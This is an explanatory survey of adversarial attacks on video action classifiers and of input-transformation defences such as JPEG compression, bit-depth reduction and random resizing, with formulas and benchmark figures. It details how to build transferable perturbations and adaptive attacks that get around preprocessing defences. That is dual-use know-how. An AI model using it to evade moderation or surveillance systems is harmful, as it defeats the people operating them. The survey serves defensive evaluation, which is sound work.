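# Input augmentation as a defence against transferable adversarial video attacks

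## Adversarial videos, attackers and defences: the basics

A video classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, usually the name of a human action, to a video clip. Like image classifiers, video classifiers can be made to turn a right answer into a wrong one by carefully chosen pixel changes that are too small to notice. The same changes often work on more than one model, so an attacker can prepare them on their own model and use them against a system they have never inspected. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an uploader who evades content moderation and someone who alters the action that a surveillance system recognises.

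One defence that takes little compute is input augmentation, which transforms every incoming video before it is classified. The operator might compress the video, resize it, add noise or reorder the frames, hoping that this breaks the attack but leaves the action recognisable.

### What a classifier takes in and returns

A video classifier takes a short clip as input. In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut 64 consecutive frames from a video and kept every other one, leaving 32. Each frame is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, so the input is a block of 32 × 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, about 4.8 million. The network returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. For longer videos, a system may classify several clips and combine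 the results.

Researchers commonly test on three public collections of labelled clips. UCF-101 has 13,320 videos of 101 actions, and HMDB-51 is smaller and covers 51 classes of human motion. Kinetics-400 is much larger, with about 240,000 training clips of 400 actions.

Six classifiers recur in these tests. All are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the input. In each network, some or all of the filters extend through time as well as across the frame, so they can respond to motion.

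- C3D is an early network built from such three-dimensional filters.
- I3D takes the flat filters of an image network and "inflates" them along the time axis.
- Non-local adds blocks to I3D that compute the response at each position as a weighted sum of the features at all positions, however far apart in space or time.
- SlowFast has two pathways, a slow one for objects and scenery and a fast one for motion.
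- ir-CSN (interaction-reduced channel-separated network) splits its filters into cheaper parts to save computation.
- X3D is a slimmed-down relative of SlowFast's fast pathway. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, gave it 16 frames, and gave I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN 32.

These are no longer the newest designs. VCR-Bench covers 30 classifiers, many of them transformers, but most published work on video defences used the older networks.

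### The perturbation and its budget

In this section, x is the original clip, y is its correct label and f(x) is the model's answer. An adversarial video is a clip x + δ, where δ is a small perturbation and f(x + δ) ≠ y. The perturbation contains 4.8 million numbers, one for each colour value in the clip. "Small" usually means that each of these numbers is between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are common when the attacker has full access to the target model, and 16/255 is common in transfer attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε to 16/255 or less for still images because changes of that size look like slight noise, if a viewer notices them at all.

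The definition above describes an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong answer.

Researchers cap how much an attack can change each pixel mainly for convenience, and real attackers may have no reason to respect that cap. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that failing the test is still informative, because a model that fails against capped perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

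Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation does little harm. Kurakin and colleagues point out that classifiers misclassify adversarial inputs far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much stronger. The harm comes from the direction of the change, which the attacker gets from the gradient.

### Following the gradient

A network's loss J measures how wrong its answer is. For a classifier, J is normally −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In training, engineers compute how J changes with each of the network's weights and adjust the weights to lower J. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how J changes with each colour value of the input, then adjusts those values to raise J.

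The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one jump of size ε. Kurakin and colleagues turned it into a series of small steps, which later papers call I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. Starting from x₀ = x, the attacker repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)) )

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the input, α is the step size, and Clip pulls every value back to within ε of the original and within the range 0 to 255.

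For example, a pixel might have a red value of 120, with ε = 4 and α = 1 on the 0–255 scale. If the gradient there is +0.0002, raising the value would slightly increase the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so the value becomes 121. A neighbouring value of 87 with a gradient of −0.03 becomes 86. Every other value in the clip moves by one in the same way, and the attacker then recomputes the gradient on the altered clip. If the first value's gradient stays positive, the value reaches 124 after four steps. A fifth step would raise it to 125, which is more than ε from the original, so clipping returns it to 124.

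These small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose the gradient has an average size of one millionth. If the loss were linear, changing each of 4.8 million values by one in the harmful direction would raise the loss by about 4.8. Since J = −log p, that would cut the probability of the correct label from nearly 100% to under 1%. Real loss surfaces curve, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step.

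*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made a closely related attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test. PGD uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can run it from several such points. Carlini and colleagues regard the two attacks as nearly identical apart from the random start, and see little use in testing a defence on both.

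Undefended video classifiers have almost no resistance to such attacks. Hwang and colleagues ran 30 steps of I-FGSM with ε = 4/255 on videos that all four of their models had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0.3% for I3D, 2.3% for SlowFast, 8.3% for ir-CSN and 1.8% for X3D.

### What the attacker knows

Those attacks needed the target model's own gradient, which many attackers cannot get. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by their access to the model and to the defence, and three cases matter here.

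The transfer attacker has neither. They build the perturbation on a source model that they own, usually with a technique that keeps it from fitting that model too closely, and then submit the finished video to the target. They get no feedback from the target while building it. This is the weakest position of the three. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, PGD with ε = 4/255, run directly on an undefended Non-local network, reduced accuracy on UCF-101 to 8.9%. Their transfer attack, with four times the budget, reduced it only to 32.3%, averaged over attacks between Non-local and SlowFast.

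The gray-box attacker has the full target model but does not know that a defence processes its inputs first. This situation can arise when a company downloads a public classifier and adds a private preprocessing step. Papers use the term differently. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who lacks one component of the model itself.

The adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been fully specified. If the defence is a transformation T, the attacker treats f(T(x)) as a single model and differentiates through it. If T is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of T (expectation over transformation, EOT). If T has no usable gradient, the attacker replaces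 it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA).

Jiang and colleagues give their adaptive attacker full access to the target model as well, but an attacker may know about either the model or the defence without knowing about the other. For example, a transfer attacker without access to the target can still guess that it compresses its inputs and prepare for that on the source model. Carlini and colleagues think it unreasonable to assume that a defence will stay secret, even when the model does. They allow the defender to hide the random numbers, provided the system draws fresh ones for each input and the attacker may know their distribution. They consider success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum that is no evidence of security against later attacks.

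"Black-box" is a broader term than any of these. It covers both transfer attacks and query attacks, in which someone sends the target thousands of slightly different videos and uses the returned scores or labels to work out which changes help. Carlini and colleagues note that query attacks on images can need more than 100,000 queries. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says query attacks on video are resource-intensive because a clip contains so many values. Jiang and colleagues call the query setting "soft black-box" and leave it out of their main tests because, they argue, operators increasingly limit repeated access.

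Every query passes through the defence, so a query attacker can learn how the defended system behaves without knowing what the defence is. But the operator can count queries and block further ones. A transfer attacker may need to submit only one video, so the operator has no pattern of repeated queries to look for.

### Transforming the input, retraining the model, raising an alarm

An input-augmentation defence replaces f(x) with f(T(x)) at inference. T may be JPEG compression, a random crop and resize, added noise, blur, a rotation or a reshuffling of frames. The word "augmentation" comes from training, where engineers apply similar operations to enlarge a dataset, but this defence does not retrain f. Its main appeal is that the operator can therefore put T in front of any classifier, including one bought from somebody else. Some versions draw T at random several times and combine the outputs.

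Defenders use input augmentation in the hope that it will disrupt the adversarial perturbation more than the video's content. But in an early experiment with still images, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the printouts with a phone. A large fraction still fooled the classifier, although nobody had designed them to survive this process.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels,

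min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner part finds the worst perturbation within the budget for each training example, and the outer part adjusts the weights to cope with it. It does help on video. Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020), in *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, report that PGD with ε = 4/255 cut a 3D ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, from 76.9% to 2.56% on UCF-101, and that adversarial training brought accuracy under the same attack up to 33.94%. That is a large gain, and still less than half of what the model scores on untouched videos. The method is also expensive, because training must generate fresh attacks continually.

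A detector changes neither the video nor the model. AdvIT, for instance, checks whether neighbouring frames are consistent with the motion between them and flags those that are not. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, object that such methods can only detect whether a video is adversarial. They do not provide the correct label, so the operator has to reject the video or pass it to a person.

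### Three measures, and two ways to misread them

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked videos that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack. A defence can change both, so a fair report gives each figure with and without it. Attack success rate is the share of attacked videos on which the model errs as the attacker wants. Plinskiy and colleagues count only videos that the model had right to begin with, since the attacker can take no credit for the rest. If an untargeted attack only ever turns right answers into wrong ones, then

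robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The measures can rank models differently. In VCR-Bench, UniFormerV2, a recent classifier, has the highest clean accuracy, 86.73%, but attacks succeed on 68.89% of the videos it classifies correctly, which leaves a robust accuracy of 26.98%. TSM, an older classifier, has a clean accuracy of only 63.09% but a slightly higher robust accuracy, 28.45%, because attacks on it succeed less often.

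High robust accuracy may mean only that the attack was weak. Averaged over the benchmark's models, a crop-and-resize defence keeps 71.4% robust accuracy against an attack called ST-Adv and 9.2% against I-FGSM. But the same models score 67.0% against ST-Adv with no defence, so the defence adds only 4.4 percentage points against that attack.

An attack that is strong against the undefended model and weak only against the defended one is harder to spot. Jiang and colleagues tested temporal shuffling, a defence that rearranges short runs of frames, on the Non-local network and UCF-101. Without the defence, accuracy was 8.9% under PGD and 11.8% under Wei and colleagues' temporal translation attack, so the two attacks looked about equally strong. Neither used knowledge of the defence. With shuffling, accuracy was 84.1% under PGD but 12.9% under temporal translation, so testing with PGD alone would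 have made the defence look very good.

The strength of a test depends on the attack's settings as well as the choice of attack. Kinfu and Vidal found that PGD on video is strong only within a narrow range of step sizes, with the best value near 0.2(ε + 1), or 1.8 when ε = 8. If a tester allows a budget of 8 but takes five steps of 0.5, no pixel value can move by more than 2.5, and more than two thirds of the budget goes unused. If the defended model then scored 60%, that would be due more to the tester's settings than to the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend simple checks for this problem: doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves, trying other step sizes, and confirming that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the budget is very large. They put more weight on attacks built for the particular defence, as does *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example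 Defenses* (2020), which develops a separate attack for each of thirteen published defences.

The choice of test videos can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a model classifies 700 of 1,000 videos correctly, and the tester keeps only those 700, so that undefended clean accuracy is 100% by construction. With the defence on, the model classifies 665 of the 700 correctly without an attack and 560 after one. The paper reports 95% clean and 80% robust accuracy. Over all 1,000 videos, the figures would be 66.5% and 56%, or slightly higher if the defence corrects any of the other 300.

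This kind of selection is normal practice because it puts different models on the same footing. Hwang and colleagues drew ten videos for each of the 400 Kinetics classes and kept the 1,900, a little under half, that all four of their classifiers classified correctly. Jiang and colleagues also used only videos that every model classified correctly. Videos on which several networks agree are probably easier than average, and so more likely to survive both a transformation and an attack, which would push the figures up further. The samples can also be small. Jiang and colleagues tested on about 100 videos per dataset, where an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of roughly ten points either way.

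## How an attack built on one video model fools another

A transfer attacker uses the source model's gradient to find changes that raise its loss, hoping they will also raise the target model's loss. This often works because separately trained networks rely on many of the same features. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, mapped the image regions that mattered most to three ordinary image classifiers and found that the maps looked alike. A perturbation that disrupts those regions for one classifier therefore has a good chance of disrupting them for another.

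But the gradient also reflects quirks of the source model, and an attack that follows it closely will exploit them. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked the image classifier Inception-v3 with a budget of 15/255. I-FGSM fooled it on 99.9% of the test images, but the same perturbed images fooled three other undefended networks only 8.9% to 14.8% of the time. The one-step FGSM fooled Inception-v3 less often (64.6%) but the other three more often (21.7% to 23.5%). Xie and colleagues call this overfitting. An attack that takes many steps against one model comes to depend on that model's quirks, just as a network trained too long on too few examples learns their accidental details.

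### Video models rely on different frames

Video models may also differ in which moments of a clip they use to recognise an action. Wei and colleagues tested this before designing their temporal translation attack. They used 50-layer and 101-layer versions of Non-local, SlowFast and TPN (Temporal Pyramid Network), which combines features from several depths to handle actions of different speeds. For each of 400 Kinetics clips, they blanked one frame at a time, recorded how much each model's loss rose, and ranked the frames by that rise. They then compared the rankings between models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

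Between different architectures, the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.13. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because correlations between two versions of the same architecture were also low, at 0.19 to 0.28, even though perturbations built on the larger Non-local network transfer well to the smaller one. Blanking one frame probably changes the loss so little that much of the ranking is noise. A second measure, which scores each frame using the network's internal gradients, separates the models more clearly, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.74 within an architecture and −0.02 to 0.24 between architectures.

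### Temporal translation, step by step

If a perturbation depends on where the source model expects the important moments to fall, the attacker can move those moments around while building it. At each step of the attack, the attacker does the following:

1. Shift the current clip by i frames, for every i from −L to L. Frames that drop off one end come back in at the other.
2. Run all 2L + 1 clips through the source model and compute the gradient of the loss for each.
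3. Shift each gradient back by i frames, so that it lines up with the original clip again.
4. Add the gradients together with fixed weights, and use the total in place of the ordinary gradient.

In symbols, the combined gradient is

g = Σ wᵢ · TR₋ᵢ( ∇J( f(TRᵢ(x + δ)), y ) ), summed over i from −L to L,

where f is the source model, TRᵢ shifts a clip by i frames, and wᵢ is the weight for that shift. The attacker then updates the clip as in I-FGSM and clips it to the budget.

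With L = 1, a four-frame clip A B C D has two shifted copies, D A B C and B C D A. The original order has a weight of ½ and each copy has a weight of ¼. If the gradient for one red value in frame B is +0.6 in the original order, −0.9 when B comes third and −0.5 when B comes first, the weighted total is 0.3 − 0.225 − 0.125 = −0.05. A plain attack would raise the red value, but temporal translation lowers it, because raising it helps the attack on the source model only when B is the second frame.

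Wei and colleagues set L to 7, so each step uses 15 gradients, and chose bell-shaped weights. The unshifted clip gets about 17% of the total weight, and the two clips shifted by seven frames get about 0.2% each. They limited the perturbation to 16/255 and tested the attack on one clip per class, using only clips that all six models classified correctly.

MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM by following a running total of past gradients, so that the direction changes less from step to step. Ten steps of it fooled the targets on 40.6% of Kinetics clips and 33.6% of UCF-101 clips, averaged over three source models. Adding temporal translation raised those figures to 63.5% and 44.8%. The targets had no defence; a later section covers defended ones. The averages somewhat overstate how well the attack transfers between architectures, because one of the five targets for each source was the smaller version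 of the source's own architecture.

The choice of source model also mattered. When the attacker used TPN, temporal translation added less than one percentage point to FGSM's success rate against the larger SlowFast model. Wei and colleagues suggest that TPN is less sensitive to temporal patterns, so there is less for the method to correct.

As in Xie and colleagues' experiment, taking more steps lowered the success rate. With Non-local as the source model, temporal translation succeeded 66.8% of the time with one step and 51.4% with ten. Wei and colleagues think iterative attacks overfit more easily on video because a clip has so many values to adjust. Shifting the clip removes some of this overfitting, and momentum helps reduce the rest.

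They also tried moving frames to random positions instead of shifting the whole clip a little. Success fell from 65.6% to 58.1% with one step, and from 43.4% to 23.3% with ten. They argue that small shifts give a steadier gradient. So the copies must differ from the original, but apparently not so much that the source model's gradients for them have little in common.

### Why transformed copies help

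Temporal translation is a video version of an older idea from image attacks. Instead of raising the loss on one exact input, the attacker raises the average loss over many altered copies,

E[ J( f(T(x + δ)), y ) ],

where f is the source model and T is a transformation drawn at random. Some pixel changes work only when they line up exactly with the source model's filters, or with the frame on which it happens to rely. These fail on many of the copies, so they contribute little to the average. The changes that survive depend less on the details of one model, and are more likely to work on another.

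Xie and colleagues' method, input diversity, is the simplest example. At each step, with probability 0.5, the attacker enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels, then pads it to 330 with randomly placed zeros. The attacker computes the gradient through this operation and takes a normal I-FGSM step. Success against the three other undefended networks rose from 8.9–14.8% to 21.4–35.5%, while success on Inception-v3, the network used to build the attack, stayed at 99.9%. Adding momentum raised success against the other three to 47.9–63.9%, but the combined attack fooled three adversarially trained networks only 7.0–14.3% of the time.

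Random resizing and padding began as a defence. Xie and colleagues adopted it because it broke ordinary adversarial images, which made the transformed images useful for building a stronger attack. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes the same connection and describes the attack as benefiting from the defence. The formula above also underlies expectation over transformation, although Xie and colleagues draw one transformation per step instead of averaging over several. An attacker who uses input diversity only to improve transfer therefore also prepares the perturbation, to some extent, for a defence that resizes its inputs, perhaps without knowing that the target has one.

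Dong and colleagues designed their translation-invariant attack to fool defended classifiers. They noticed that these classifiers rely on different regions of the image from ordinary ones, either because they trained on different data or because they transform the input first. A perturbation aimed at the regions that matter to an undefended source model will therefore partly miss the regions that matter to a defended one. To address this, the attack raises the loss over copies of the image shifted by up to k pixels in each direction. With k = 10, there are 21 × 21 = 441 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow.

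They avoid this with an approximation. Convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way when an object moves by a few pixels, so the gradient for a shifted image should be close to the gradient for the original. The attacker can compute one gradient, shift it 441 ways and take a weighted average, which amounts to blurring it with a fixed kernel W. The one-step version is

x_adv = x + ε · sign( W ∗ ∇J(x, y) ),

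where ∗ stands for convolution. The extra cost is negligible. Their strongest attack fooled eight defended image classifiers 82% of the time on average, without access to any of them. Temporal translation borrows the weighting scheme but not the shortcut, and computes all of its gradients separately.

Transforming the input does not improve transfer from every source model. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that input diversity can reduce transfer when the source model is itself robust to attack, and that resizing causes most of the reduction. Earlier work had treated these transformations as useful for any source model.

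### Attacking video with image models

All the video attacks so far need a video classifier as the source. Image classifiers are easier to get, and researchers found early on that they could help. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) used perturbations from an image model as a first guess, then corrected them patch by patch by querying the target. Their targeted attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time but needed 34,000 to 84,000 queries on average.

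The team behind temporal translation then did without queries altogether. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, perturb each frame separately using a network trained only on still images. Such a network has no labels for human actions, so there is no classification loss to raise. The attacker uses the network's internal features instead. If gₗ(xⁱ) is the output of layer l for frame i, the attack looks for the δ within the budget that minimises

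cos( gₗ(xⁱ + δ), gₗ(xⁱ) ).

The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A classifier scores a class highly when the features point roughly the same way as that class's weights, so turning the features away lowers the score of the correct class. The attack starts from a tiny constant perturbation because the cosine is at its maximum when δ is zero, where its gradient is also zero. It then runs for 60 steps on each frame, and the attacker reassembles the frames into a clip.

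This works if video models compute similar features, and they do to a fair degree. As the attack pushed an image model's features away from their original direction, the features of a Non-local video model moved away almost in proportion. Shared weights cannot explain this, since Wei and colleagues trained the video models from scratch. The attack fooled six video classifiers on an average of 75% of Kinetics clips and 62% of UCF-101 clips when the source was the image network ResNet-101, and 55% and 36% when it was VGG-16, an older design. All six targets were built on three-dimensional versions of ResNet, so their similarity to ResNet-101 probably accounts for some of the difference. Attacking four image models at once gave the best results, 77.9% on Kinetics and 65.7% on UCF-101.

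The image attack generally did better than attacks built on Non-local or SlowFast, even though it never used a video model. Attacks built on TPN outperformed it on Kinetics, perhaps because they could disrupt motion as well as appearance. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs (2025)* later adapted the image attack to video language models, to which existing attacks had transferred poorly.

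Image models have no information about motion, so Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues (2023) tried to add it in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Using Dynamic Cues*. They froze a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. They then trained a small extra block that compares all the frames of a video and produces one token per frame. The image model receives these tokens along with the patches of one randomly chosen frame, and a new output layer is trained to classify the action. The attacker can then raise an ordinary classification loss on the video while also pushing the image features away from their original direction.

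The strongest results came from DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, combined with momentum and input diversity. The main target, a video transformer called TimeSformer, classified 75.6% of unattacked Kinetics clips correctly. The attack reduced this to 51.8% without the extra tokens and 35.8% with them. For a three-dimensional ResNet, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 27.6% without the tokens and 18.3% with them. The tokens helped much less with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which reduced TimeSformer's accuracy to 61.0% without them and 56.7% with them. CLIP was the most accurate video classifier of all the adapted image models, so a more accurate source model does not necessarily make a better attack.

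Some of the improvement may not come from motion. The version without the extra tokens used only image features, while the version with them also used the correct action labels and had trained on the target's own training data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that access to the target's training data, or knowledge of how many classes it has, inflates measured transfer. However, Naseer and colleagues also report gains in a separate test where the attacker had neither the target's data nor its labels.

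The same concern applies to temporal translation, whose source and target models were trained on the same datasets. It applies less to the image-to-video attack, because that attack needs no video data or labels. But Wei and colleagues chose the attack's layers and number of steps by checking which settings best fooled the Kinetics models, and a real attacker could not do that without querying the target.

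### Where these methods stand in 2026

Image models can serve as sources for video attacks, so progress on image attacks also matters for video. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. For most attacks, they used ResNet-50 as the source, a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 test images. The targets were eight ordinary networks, including ResNet-50 itself, and five defences. The table gives the percentage of images that each target misclassified. ViT is a vision transformer, and DiffPure is a defence that cleans the image with a generative model before classification.

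| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure | Average over all 13 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| Input diversity | 71.0 | 27.5 | 41.4 | 19.9 | 49.6 |
| Translation invariance | 57.9 | 15.3 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 88.9 | 91.2 |

Input diversity and translation invariance both include momentum here, so MI-FGSM is the fair comparison. Translation invariance was designed to fool defended models, and it more than doubles success against DiffPure while adding almost nothing against the two ordinary networks in the table.

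Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success for the attack, including mistakes the model would have made anyway. On the adversarially trained network, even I-FGSM scores 39.7%, and momentum, input diversity and translation invariance add at most two points, so most of that 39.7% is probably ordinary error.

OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark, extends the idea of transformed copies by combining many transformations with random perturbations of the adversarial image and accumulating the gradients. It now far outperforms input diversity and translation invariance, so a defence tested only against those two has not had a demanding test by current standards. However, the benchmark covers only still images, so its figures do not carry over directly to video.

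Forcing a particular wrong answer remains much harder. In the targeted tests, OPS averaged 37.7%. The best method based on input transformations averaged 56.6%, but stayed below 3% against four of the five defences.

Wang and colleagues also criticise how researchers test transfer attacks. Several newer methods do no better than older ones under equal conditions, and many gain strength by computing gradients for more copies, though their papers don't report the extra computation. Some studies also test perturbations as unrounded decimal numbers, which an attacker could not store in an ordinary image file. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every adversarial image as a PNG or JPEG before testing it. Uploading a video is harder for an attacker, because common video formats discard fine detail and the perturbation has to survive that loss before any defence is applied.

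## Compressing, resizing and adding noise to frames

Video formats discard fine detail to save space. The operator of a video classifier can compress every incoming frame again, more heavily, which may remove the adversarial perturbation along with the detail. Researchers first tried this and several similar transformations on still images. For video, the operator usually applies them to each frame separately and passes the altered clip to the classifier.

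In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) compared five transformations on the image classifier ResNet-50: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, total variation minimisation, image quilting, and cropping with rescaling. They looked for operations that would damage the structure of a perturbation but leave enough of the image to classify.

### Discarding fine detail

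JPEG compression divides a frame into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for fine patterns because people notice those patterns less. Attackers also look for changes that people do not notice, so *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022) argues that JPEG should remove some of them.

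Guo and colleagues used a JPEG quality setting of 75 out of 100. With the standard tables, the step at that setting is 8 for average brightness and 50 for the finest pattern. Suppose an attack adds the finest pattern, with a strength of 13, to a block that had none. Since 13/50 is about 0.3, it rounds to zero and the pattern disappears. Now suppose the attack instead brightens the whole block slightly, raising the average-brightness term from 400 to 413. Since 413/8 is about 51.6, it rounds to 52, and the decoder restores the term as 416, so the change grows from 13 to 16. JPEG is therefore a better defence against fine-grained perturbations than against broad, smooth ones.

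Heavier compression removes more of the adversarial perturbation, but Zhang and Gao (2021) warn in *Countering Adversarial Examples* that it can abruptly reduce accuracy on unattacked images and still fail to stop attacks. In the video tests by Jiang and colleagues, JPEG compression lowered accuracy on unattacked videos by only one to three percentage points, but it stopped almost none of their attacks.

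The right JPEG quality depends on the attack. *DRIFT* (2026) tested JPEG against adversarial patches that disrupt robot-control models. At a quality of 75 or more, the attack still succeeded 75–100% of the time on two of the four task groups. At a quality of 50, its success rate fell to 2%, but rose to 28.7% when the attacker built the compression into the attack. *Shield* (2018) picks a random quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 for each image block, so the attacker can't prepare for one fixed setting.

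Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) multiplies values between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1 and rounds the results to whole numbers, where i is the number of bits to keep. Guo and colleagues kept 3 bits, which gives eight levels about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale. Everything from 92 to 127 becomes 109, so rounding removes an attack's change from 120 to 124 but enlarges a change from 126 to 130 into a jump from 109 to 146.

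If the values in a frame are evenly spread, changing each by 4 pushes about 11% of them into a different level, and changing each by 16, the usual transfer budget, pushes about 44%. Each value that changes level moves by 36 instead of 4 or 16, so the average change over a large, varied region stays about the same. The method probably works best on flat areas whose values lie far from a boundary between levels. It also turns smooth gradients, such as a clear sky, into visible bands. In a video, the edges of those bands may flicker as the light changes, and a classifier could mistake the flicker for motion.

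*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) explains that reducing the number of colours is suited to countering small changes to many pixels, while a median filter is suited to countering large changes to a few. The filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks but keeps edges sharp. Most transfer attacks on video change nearly every pixel slightly, so the filter is less useful against them.

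Wavelet denoising also separates coarse from fine detail, but without fixed blocks. In its simplest form, it replaces two neighbouring values with their average and half their difference, then repeats this on the averages. For example, 120 and 126 become 123 and 3. The software deletes or shrinks small differences, which are more likely to be noise, and keeps large ones, which usually mark edges. With a threshold of 4, this pair becomes 123 and 123, while an edge between 60 and 180 is kept. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, wavelet denoising left clean accuracy at 98–100%, but like JPEG it gave almost no protection.

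### Rebuilding the frame

Total variation minimisation discards some of the pixels and fills the gaps with the simplest picture that fits the rest. Guo and colleagues kept each pixel with a probability of one half and solved

min over z of ‖ M ⊙ (z − x) ‖₂ + λ · TV(z),

where x is the incoming frame, z is the rebuilt one, and M is 1 for the pixels they kept and 0 for the others. The first term keeps z close to x at the chosen pixels. TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term favours smooth pictures, and λ sets the balance between the two. This should remove small, local variations, and the random choice of pixels also breaks up any pattern that depends on all of them.

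It also smooths away real texture, and it is slow because the software has to solve a new optimization problem for every input, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. In one test, Guo and colleagues averaged the classifier's predictions over ten reconstructions of each image. Doing the same for each frame of a 32-frame clip would mean solving 320 such problems.

Image quilting replaces the whole picture with pieces of other pictures. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from unattacked images. For each part of the incoming image, they found the most similar patches, used one of them, and joined the pieces along the least visible seams. The result contains no pixel that the attacker changed, but the attacker keeps some influence because the attacked image still determines the choice of patches.

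Quilting severely reduced accuracy on unattacked images when the classifier had not been trained on quilted ones. It may do more harm on video, since the software could choose different patches for the same object in consecutive frames and make it flicker.

An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 76% of unattacked images without any defence. When attackers did not know about the defence, total variation minimisation and quilting each let it recognise 30–40% of attacked images. After Guo and colleagues retrained the network on quilted images, it scored 70.1% without an attack and 65.6% under I-FGSM perturbations built on the original network. Accuracy fell to 33.2% when they built the perturbations on the retrained network, still without the quilting step. So about half of the apparent protection came from the attacker using the wrong network. Retraining is also impossible when the operator cannot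 change the classifier.

### Random resizing and padding

Resizing keeps most of a frame's detail but changes its position. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed random resizing and zero-padding as a defence, and they later built the same steps into their input diversity attack. For a 299-pixel image, the defence chose among 12,528 arrangements of size and position. They expected even a small shift to spoil many-step attacks, because these overfit to one network.

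Random resizing reduced accuracy only slightly on unattacked images. Accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.3% on images that the undefended networks all classified correctly. The benefit against attacks depended heavily on the attack. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 to 0%, and random resizing brought it back to 98.3%. DeepFool stops as soon as it succeeds, which leaves little margin, so almost any disturbance can undo the attack. Against one-step FGSM with a budget of 10/255, resizing raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

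Guo and colleagues tried a stronger version, which cut thirty random 90-pixel squares from each 224-pixel image, enlarged them and averaged the classifier's predictions. This was the best of their five defences when the classifier was not retrained, with 40–60% of attacked images classified correctly. They attribute some of its success to ResNet-50's earlier training on random crops. For video, the operator would probably use the same crop sizes and positions for every frame in a clip, because changing them between frames would make the picture shake.

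### Early defences that used motion

A defender can also compare neighbouring frames in a video. Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, did this to counter sparse attacks, which change only a few frames. Their temporal defence divides an attacked frame into patches and, for each one, finds the most similar patch in a clean neighbouring frame. It then rebuilds the attacked frame from the matching patches and the remaining differences, coarsely rounded. The rounding is meant to remove the perturbation.

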